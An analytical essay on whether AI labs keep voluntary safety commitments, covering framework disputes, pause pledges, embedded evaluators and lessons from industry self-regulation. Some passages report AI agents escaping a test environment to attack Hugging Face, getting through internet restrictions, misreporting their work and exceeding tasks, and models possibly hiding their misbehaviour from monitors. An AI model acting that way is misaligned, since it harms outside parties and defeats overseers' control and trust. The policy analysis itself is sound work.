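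Google and the Midas Project, a watchdog, disagreed about whether a model was new. On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. Google's framework requires fresh risk evaluations after "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked for them, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run further tests and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate safety document, and the Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had run on this new model from the start. If so, people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of the previous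 one.

The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released that same month and rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's defence depended on the model lacking long-range autonomy, but the company said it had no robust way to measure that autonomy.

None of the three companies withdrew its model or paid a fine as a result, and the only visible consequence was criticism from people who follow AI policy closely. In the earlier formula, the chance of detection *p* was high, at least for xAI, where anyone could spot the conflict by comparing two numbers. But *q* and *F* were low, because nobody had the authority to reject a company's explanation and few customers would have changed suppliers over these disputes.

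### Changing the rule instead of breaking it

A company that sets its own safety rules can change them instead of breaking them. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy required it to pause development if a model became too capable for the available safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic removed that commitment and promised instead to consider a pause under conditions that depend partly on competitors.

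Anthropic gave two main reasons. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *Time* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure" under the old policy to declare that a dangerous capability was absent, because finding one could have stopped the company's work while its rivals continued. He does not think Anthropic gave in to this pressure.

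Kaplan's argument supports a shared rule over a unilateral one, and it is hard to fault if rivals really would carry on. Karnofsky's argument is really about who does the judging. A strict rule puts pressure on a company to skew its own tests when a bad result would hurt it. An independent tester would relieve some of that pressure without softening the rule.

METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them since February 2026. Frequent revision can be justified, since a policy written in 2023 could not have anticipated the models of 2026, but it makes a promise hard to rely on. Companies that share a rule could address this by requiring six months' notice of any amendment or the consent of the other signatories, neither of which the labs' own frameworks require.

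In December 2025, METR found that eight of the twelve published frameworks included conditions for halting development. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the report as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a lasting replacement.

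### Clauses that depend on rivals

Several frameworks now allow a company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without them. One reviewer for the Index noted that OpenAI's framework allows this.

These clauses are sensible because once a rival has released a dangerous capability, a careful lab that holds back loses business and may do little to reduce the total danger. The clauses also resemble the grim trigger, since each company's restraint depends on its rivals' restraint.

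The resemblance is misleading, though, because a threat to relax safeguards deters a rival only if the rival would suffer from it, and a lab that has already abandoned caution may not mind. Each company also decides for itself whether a competitor's conduct justifies relaxing its own safeguards. The competitor may never have agreed to any commitments. DeepSeek, for example, did not sign the ones made in Seoul.

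The clauses can also spread one company's lapse to the rest. Suppose a lab has five rivals, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of dropping an important safeguard in any year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41 per cent, and the lab may then follow. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes the result as a vicious cycle, in which looser commitments speed up development, which encourages companies to loosen their commitments further.

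In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. The Future of Life Institute points out that no company offered to go first and that the proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause or who would judge compliance.

### The statement against Anthropic

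The Center for AI Safety published its "MisAnthropic" statement on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The center declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, undercutting its own safety pledges, and lobbying for self-serving regulation. The signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow and an xAI co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment from The National (*Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, 2026).

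Anthropic still raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering. The statement came too late to be much of a test of how investors would react. But they had known about the weakened pause commitment for nine months, and Anthropic had presented Claude's role in building its own successors as a competitive advantage in its filing. Investors who expect to profit from faster development have little reason to punish a company for dropping a promise to pause.

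Customers and engineers could punish Anthropic for the revision by leaving, but they would have to choose a lab with a lower grade in the Index. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* says that many safety researchers hesitate to criticise the company because its leaders fund much of their field. If so, some of the people best able to spot a broken promise have a financial reason to keep quiet.

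Amodei lists examples on the other side, including delaying the Mythos model, filtering biology requests aggressively, clashing with the Pentagon and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that Anthropic gave up a good deal by making these choices, though he thinks other considerations compelled it to make several of them.

### When OpenAI stopped

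OpenAI provides the best evidence that a company will sometimes keep an expensive promise. In mid-July 2026 agents built on its models left a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks and resumed under tighter controls. On 18 August it announced that it was also holding back the largest training run it had ever planned, according to AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026).

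OpenAI had also stopped much of the work on its next major model, Astra. In early August it had concluded that Astra might cross the company's own warning threshold for hacking ability. Its rules, which it had written itself and could have rewritten, required stronger safeguards before development could continue. It also planned a monitoring system that would need 20 per cent more computing power.

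In late September OpenAI paused training on its most capable models again, after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. A few days later it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go beyond a task without asking. The news came on the eve of OpenAI's developer conference, and Anthropic launched a competing model the same day. OpenAI planned to train the underlying model further for later releases, so it did not lose the whole investment.

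### Why it stopped

Altman said OpenAI stopped because it had always said it would act if its models' capabilities outran its safety work. Many employees wanted the industry to slow down, so conscience probably played some part. But OpenAI's technical report makes it hard to believe that conscience was the only reason. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes the report's finding that staff saw models escaping from the test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI presumably had much the same values in July, when it did stop, but by then its agents had attacked another company, and the incident soon became public. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because the July attack was also more serious and the staff may not have understood what they were seeing in May.

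Reputation mattered more than usual that summer because OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares. Analysts told the Associated Press that a cautious image might appeal to investors and help the companies shape future rules (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that people want to know AI is being developed safely, and that this starts with the companies' own actions.

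OpenAI also faced legal and political pressure. Florida's attorney general had sued the company in June and later asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. A Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue AI agents for the week of the cancellation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Senator Sanders had demanded a halt to development a week before the August slowdown, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*. The Florida lawsuit was probably more worrying than the threat of new federal rules, since it was already under way and Trump had called talk of AI's danger to humanity a "hoax".

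Commercial interest also explains part of the September decision. An agent that misreports its work and uses tools without permission is a bad product, and customers would have noticed. The August slowdown is better evidence of restraint, because it protected outsiders from a model that was not yet on sale.

The most likely explanation for the August slowdown therefore seems to be publicity about a real victim, with lawsuits and a share sale in the background. The disputes over xAI, Google and GPT-5.3-Codex had no identifiable victim, and those companies carried on. Concern for reputation may therefore restrain companies fairly well after a visible accident but poorly before one, when they skip a test or stretch a definition.

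It also depends on the accident becoming known. Before the incident, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. The public learned about the May escapes from the company's own report, three months after they happened. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026) reported that in September Altman conceded OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing other incidents.

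## Whether breaches inside an AI company can be detected

Different rules would require an inspector to see different things inside an AI company, and outsiders can see very little of this for themselves.

| Rule | What an inspector would need to see | What outsiders can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model before release | The tests, the raw results and the exact version tested | How the released model behaves |
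| Protect model weights from theft | Access logs, staff permissions and results of practice attacks | Almost nothing until a theft becomes public |
| Control the internal use of unreleased models | A list of those models, what each may do and the monitoring records | Almost nothing |
| Limit the computing power spent on training | Logs of each training run | The rough size of a company's data centres, but not how it divides their use |
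| Limit the use of AI to build AI | Records of which models write code and run experiments | The pace of public releases and the company's own statements |

METR's 11-week study at Anthropic, between August and October 2026, shows how much the public can miss. Anthropic had finished training three models since July that it had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had continued at its old pace apart from one jump. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that AI assistance caused most of the acceleration.

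*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that, even with this access, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the test scores. If labs had agreed to cap progress at 1.5 times its old pace, METR could not have established whether Anthropic was complying.

### Reports that companies write themselves

The easiest way to check a company is to make it publish its test results and its reasoning. But the company chooses what to include, and outsiders often can't repeat its tests because nobody else has the version of the model it tested. A careful reader can still catch weak arguments. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through automated research. The review, from May, found that the published report did not adequately support this conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to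 revise the report. A false number would be harder to catch without access to the underlying evidence.

Incident reporting, which covers events such as a model escaping its test environment, works only if the company notices the event, and company monitoring has gaps. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. In October, METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, which also exposed new weaknesses. METR has also warned that AI systems may start to hide evidence of their own misbehaviour. A company could therefore report in good faith that it had no incidents because it had failed to detect them.

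A lab that notices an incident may prefer not to report it, because reporting makes it look worse than a rival that hides its failures. A standards body could reduce this problem by punishing concealment much more heavily than the incident itself, but it would need a way to discover incidents that labs don't report.

### Outside audits

An auditor can compare a company's claims with internal evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot, begun in February 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The assessment covered one month. Competitors will evidently give the same outside auditor access, at least when the assessment is short and voluntary. But a company that knows when an auditor is coming can postpone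 activities it wants to hide.

Auditors who have access to a company's models still need to know what to measure. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature, because companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or disprove. An auditor can confirm that a lab kept to a waiting period, but there is no agreed way to confirm that a model would never try to undermine its developers.

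Thieves can also target an AI company's secrets through its auditors. In March 2026 attackers stole a METR access key for public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive but treated both events as near misses. Labs will cite such risks when they refuse access, sometimes with good reason, so an evaluator's security affects how much access it gets.

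### Rivals testing each other

Other AI companies already have the expertise and the computers to test a frontier model. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Both relaxed some external safeguards so that the tests could measure the models' underlying behaviour.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed some worrying behaviour, especially when users sought help with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at choosing the right instructions to follow when some conflicted, but less good at resisting attempts to talk them out of their safety training. Models from both companies sometimes flattered users, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*.

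These were useful findings about products, and each company published criticism of its competitor. The exercise could not have revealed a breach in security or in the use of unreleased models. The results were also slightly out of date when they appeared, since both companies had already released newer models.

Testing unreleased models would remove the delay, but it would also reveal a lab's upcoming models to a rival. Labs would resist that, and it would raise antitrust concerns. Two labs that test each other regularly may also become lenient with each other. American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, but they have less reason to fear that inspectors will take their customers. The later plan for SAFA relies on third-party testers instead.

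### Employees who speak up

Employees see early on what no report includes, as OpenAI's staff did with the escapes in May. But an employee who speaks up risks their career in a small industry and may own shares that would lose value.

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. Inspectors who rely on interviews will learn less if employees are afraid to talk.

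California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act forbids labs from retaliating against certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to investigate. It does not cover reports to private evaluators. Labs could fill this gap with contracts that release staff from confidentiality when they speak to an agreed inspector, and that promise two years' pay to anyone dismissed for doing so. A dismissed employee would still need a court to enforce that promise.

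### What Anthropic has done

Embedded evaluators are meant to be as independent as auditors while seeing what employees see. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such a team continuing access. He wanted the team to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess Anthropic's training process as well as its finished products. Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

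Anthropic announced its first partner, Accenture, six days later. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic also acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

The arrangement with METR is further along. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs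 indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share such details when an assessment really needs them. METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team sees.

Anthropic can't veto what METR's team publishes about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). These terms give METR more freedom to publish than the companies first wanted. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

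The embedded team had not published a major assessment by early December, but METR's separate study of how fast Anthropic is progressing gives some idea of how redaction works in practice. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would help other developers go faster.

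McCandlish's reason is serious, but a competitor deciding whether Anthropic has kept a bargain would have to trust METR's judgement. That may be acceptable if the labs chose METR together, but less so if Anthropic chose it alone.

METR has at least been willing to disagree with its host, Anthropic. It also reviewed the company's August report on the risks of automated research, and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). A shared agreement would need findings like this, but METR's review appeared on 5 November, nearly four months after 15 July.

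### What OpenAI has done

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed all four but concluded that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors cannot access the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which employees they may talk to.

| Evaluator | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Its findings without approval, subject to narrow redactions |
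| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Findings that Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models could secretly subvert their developers | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run, with a broader study of monitoring still under discussion | Terms not announced in detail |
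| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks examining the quality of alignment tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds |

Under its contract, Apollo can't publish something an OpenAI employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. This protects OpenAI from rumour but weakens the main advantage of working on site, which is hearing things from employees.

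None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policy. They may well discover dangerous behaviour in a model, and OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting them when no law required it, but so far they do little to detect broken promises. All three dismissed researchers regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's commitment. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027.

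### Who pays and who can dismiss them

METR is funded by donations and announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in six months. It refuses money from the companies it evaluates and from their employees, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*. It does accept free use of their models, and its staff includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that these social ties would disqualify many of METR's people under accountants' independence rules.

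Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations, and that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic says that money from a common pool or a government would be better, but that neither source exists yet. The labs could create a common pool themselves.

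Gyges also points out that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has there. Even if Anthropic gives up its veto over a report, it can still end METR's access afterwards. Dismissing an evaluator in the middle of an investigation would attract attention, which gives METR some protection. Letting a four-month contract expire would attract much less, so I worry more about how quietly the short contracts at OpenAI can end than about what they forbid.

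Labs that wanted firmer protection could appoint evaluators for fixed terms of several years and let only the standards body remove them. Evaluators could also have the right to publish a final report whenever their access ends.

### How long a breach might stay hidden

Suppose that inspectors have a 0.2 probability of finding a particular breach each quarter. They would then have a 59 per cent chance of finding it within a year (1 − 0.8<sup>4</sup>), and would take five quarters on average (1/0.2). Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in much less time. With the payoffs in the earlier example of two rival labs, a company would keep the bargain only if it gave the next quarter at least 0.83 times the weight of the current one, compared with 0.50 if inspectors always found a breach after one quarter.

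This calculation assumes that each inspection has the same chance of finding a breach, even after earlier ones have failed. That overstates the chance of detection if some systems are permanently off limits. Suppose half of all possible breaches are where inspectors can't look, and inspectors have a 40 per cent chance each quarter of finding any given breach among the rest. The overall chance in the first quarter is still 20 per cent, but it reaches only 44 per cent within a year and can never pass 50 per cent, no matter how often the inspectors return. Opening the hidden half to the same inspectors would raise the yearly figure to 87 per cent.

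### Paying auditors from a common pool

An inspector who finds a breach also has to report it. The best evidence on how payment affects honesty comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment there with 473 industrial plants that already had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who sent the results to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

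The researchers left 240 plants under this system and randomly chose the other 233 for a new one. Under the new system, each plant had a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate team re-measured a random sample of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, a common air pollutant, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, where a standard deviation measures how much pollution typically varies between plants. The reduction came mainly from the worst polluters.

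The treated plants received all the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. Labs could copy the random assignment and the common pool fairly easily through SAFA. Re-measurement would be harder to copy. A second team can put a probe into the same chimney, but two teams of AI evaluators may honestly disagree about a model's alignment. Re-measurement would work better for training logs, waiting periods and security controls.

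Gujarat's scheme also had a government behind it. Audits were mandatory, and the regulator that ran the scheme could fine a plant or shut it down. It tended to save its harshest penalties for extreme violations, which probably explains why the worst polluters cleaned up most. A private pool might make AI auditors just as honest, but a lab with a bad report would have less to fear.

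## Whether membership changes conduct: the chemical industry

In the 1990s, American chemical companies in a programme called Responsible Care had shared safety codes, but no compulsory outside audit and, in practice, no punishment for breaking the codes. Federal law made factories report their toxic emissions, so researchers could check whether members behaved better than non-members.

### How Responsible Care began

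The programme started in Canada, where Dow found in the early 1980s that its own good conduct did little for its reputation. People who lived within six kilometres of a Dow plant had opinions about Dow itself, but people further away judged it by their opinion of chemical companies in general, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*. The Canadian trade association had written a one-page, non-binding statement of good intentions in 1979. Some members wouldn't sign it because their lawyers feared that a judge might hold them to it after an accident.

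In 1984 a chemical release at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. That year the Canadian association made the statement a condition of membership, and it later added six detailed codes of practice. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted the programme in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989.

Every American member had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed procedures and left the results to each company. For example, one required "ongoing reduction" of waste without stating how much. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could have met that requirement by using less office paper.

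Companies assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the reports. The association had a policy of expelling persistent offenders but never expelled anyone. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* that at first only a consultant knew how individual members were doing. In 1996 the board gave members until the end of 1999 to adopt every practice, and began telling one of its committees which companies were behind. Some companies reportedly resigned rather than face the pressure, which is a weakness of any association that members can leave freely.

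### Whether members cleaned up faster

King and Lenox studied 3,606 factories, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was. To avoid rating a factory as dirty just because it was large, they estimated normal emissions for a factory of its size and type, then measured how far its emissions were above or below that figure.

Companies that polluted heavily for their size and sector were more likely to belong to the programme. Members also improved more slowly than non-members after 1990, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year relative to their sectors. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions while falling behind non-members.

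After 1990, reductions accelerated mostly among companies outside the programme. The annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have worked mainly by directing public attention to companies that had not joined.

One explanation for the members' poor performance is that membership works like insurance. After an accident, a member could argue that it had followed accepted practice, and outsiders could not easily tell a diligent member from a lazy one. A dirty company has the most to gain from that protection, and so the most reason to join. Economists call this adverse selection, which also occurs when health insurance mainly attracts people who expect to be ill. Once a company has the protection, it has less reason to spend money on cleaning up.

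### Who chooses to join

Members' slower progress could reflect which companies joined rather than any effect of membership. For example, companies with old equipment might cut emissions by 3 per cent a year and companies with modern equipment by 6 per cent, whether or not they join. If only the companies with old equipment join, members will trail by three percentage points a year even though the programme has no effect. This is called selection bias. It can also make a programme look more effective than it is, if the companies that join were about to improve anyway.

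King and Lenox tried to remove the bias by comparing each company with itself before and after it joined or left. The difference between members and non-members was then no longer statistically significant. But this test could use only the few companies that changed their membership.

*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft of a study Gamper-Rabindran and Finger published in 2013, uses a cleverer method. A company joins the programme with all its plants, but each plant has its own neighbours and local regulators. Political pressure over a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would also bring in its Louisiana plant, but that pressure gives Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana. If plants like the Louisiana one get cleaner when pressure elsewhere leads their owners to join, the programme is probably the cause.

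The method would make the programme look better than it was if Dow developed cleaner equipment for New Jersey and then used it in Louisiana, and worse if Dow moved its dirtiest production to Louisiana.

The draft covered 2,735 plants. Before the correction, members' plants emitted about 20 per cent more toxic air pollution per employee than other plants. The correction shrank the gap to between 3 and 5 per cent, which was not distinguishable from zero. In the published version, which covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 per cent. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year, so joining would have cancelled more than three years of normal progress. The change between versions is a good reason not to rely on the exact figure, but membership did not reduce pollution on average in either version.

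These studies answer different questions, and the answers are discouraging for both customers and programme designers. A customer who uses membership to choose a supplier wants to know whether members are cleaning up faster than other companies, whatever the reason. King and Lenox's simple comparison answers that. Someone designing a programme wants to know whether joining changes what a company does, which requires a correction like Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's.

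### Programmes that expelled members

In 2003, Lenox and Nash compared four trade association programmes to find out why some attract poor performers and others don't. They used data on more than 4,000 American companies in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. More polluting companies tended to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner companies tended to join another, according to Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*. The programmes that avoided this adverse selection had a history of expelling members who broke the rules, and the less successful ones did not. Lenox and Nash offered this link as speculation, and four programmes are too few to separate the effect of expulsion from other differences between industries.

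The association of American chemical distributors, which buy chemicals from manufacturers and resell them, has expelled members that refused to be checked. In 1995 it expelled three companies that would not send their environmental policies to an outside verifier. After it made on-site audits compulsory in 1998, it expelled nine more for refusing them. It never published the names, so these companies lost their membership without much public embarrassment.

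All twelve lost their membership for refusing to be audited. Refusal is much easier to judge than bad environmental management, because nobody can seriously dispute whether a company let the auditor in. In the earlier formula, *q*, the chance of an adverse judgment after detection, is close to one for this offence.

The distributors also had a commercial reason to be strict. Responsible Care required the big manufacturers to check their distributors, and each manufacturer used its own method. The distributors wanted one audit that every supplier would accept. A company that left the association would presumably have gone back to separate audits, and might have lost suppliers. Nash concludes that codes may work best when large, well-known companies impose them on their trading partners.

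### When the outside auditors arrived

From the mid-1990s, the American Chemistry Council offered its members an optional outside review. The reviewers checked whether procedures existed, not how well they worked, and each company owned its report. About half the members had been reviewed by July 2000.

The council then changed its programme. When Lenox's findings drew attention in 2002, the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with compulsory outside verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later cited a federal report that credited his research with Lenox with a direct role in improving the programme. From 2005, accredited independent auditors had to certify every member's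 management system. Members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. It compared the change in members' emissions after certification became compulsory with the change at other chemical plants over the same years, so that a general fall caused by a new law or a recession would not be attributed to certification. It also corrected for companies' choice to join. The study detected no average effect of certification on emissions.

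They could have missed a small effect, but there are also good reasons to expect little change. These auditors certified that a company had a system for setting goals and tracking progress, whereas the auditors in Gujarat measured what came out of the chimney. Certification also can't add much when the law already requires the same activities. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, an earlier draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), found that government rules covered 75 per cent of the original Responsible Care activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988.

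### Why ISO 14001 did better

Outside audits have a better record under ISO 14001, the International Organization for Standardization's environmental management standard for any industry. Like the revised Responsible Care, it requires a management system and sets no limit on emissions. In 2005 the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that certified facilities reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones. Michael Toffel reached the same conclusion a year later using a different method. According to Vidovic and colleagues, this work suggests that outside audits can stop members from shirking even when nobody publishes the results.

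The reform of Responsible Care is close to a direct test of that explanation. The council modelled its certification on ISO 14001 and let companies earn both certificates through a single audit. If audits were enough to prevent shirking, members' emissions should have begun to fall faster than other companies' after 2005, but Vidovic and colleagues found no sign of this.

A more plausible explanation is that ISO 14001 certificates were worth more to the companies holding them. In 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that they would require their main suppliers to have one. A supplier that could lose Ford's business had a strong reason to satisfy its auditor. Responsible Care, by contrast, imposed audits on companies that already belonged to a trade association, often for its lobbying and other services. The evidence for ISO 14001 is also more mixed than Potoski and Prakash's result suggests,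 because King and other researchers found in 2005 that certification was not correlated with lower emissions.

### What emissions data miss

Defenders of Responsible Care can fairly object that only one of its six codes was mainly about pollution. Nash describes a study of 16 mid-sized companies in which some said the programme had changed little beyond their paperwork, while others called it a whole new way of thinking. Nearly all 16 companies had involved employees more in relations with local communities. All had begun auditing the safety of the carriers that transported their chemicals, and a handful had dropped distributors that fell short.

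These changes probably mattered to people who lived near a plant or a delivery route. But the study had no comparison group of non-members and relied largely on what companies told the researchers. The changes also cost the companies relatively little, because the distributors and carriers did much of the work. Nash suggests that an association may find it easier to regulate its members' trading partners than the members themselves.

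The strongest evidence that membership improves conduct concerns accidents, which cost the American chemical industry $3 billion to $5 billion a year, according to *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran. The two economists had found no benefit for pollution, but they found that members did improve on accidents. The difference makes sense if companies respond to their own losses. An explosion destroys the owner's plant and makes the news, while a slow release of toxic chemicals mostly harms the neighbours and may go unnoticed.

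Canada's version also looks better than the American one. It introduced outside verification in 1994, and the association asked one member to leave for neglecting public outreach. Members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63 per cent between 1992 and 1999. However, Moffet and colleagues attribute part of this cut to government reporting rules and legal targets. The association also included nearly every Canadian chemical manufacturer, so there were few non-members to compare its members with.

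### AI codes without a penalty

Like the early Responsible Care programme, the White House Accord prescribes procedures but no penalty. A lab could monitor its models, hire an auditor and set up a board committee, and still release a dangerous model. The Accord does include an outside auditor, which Responsible Care did not require in the United States until 2005. But the chemical industry's experience gives little reason to expect an auditor to change much if a company faces no consequences for failing an audit.

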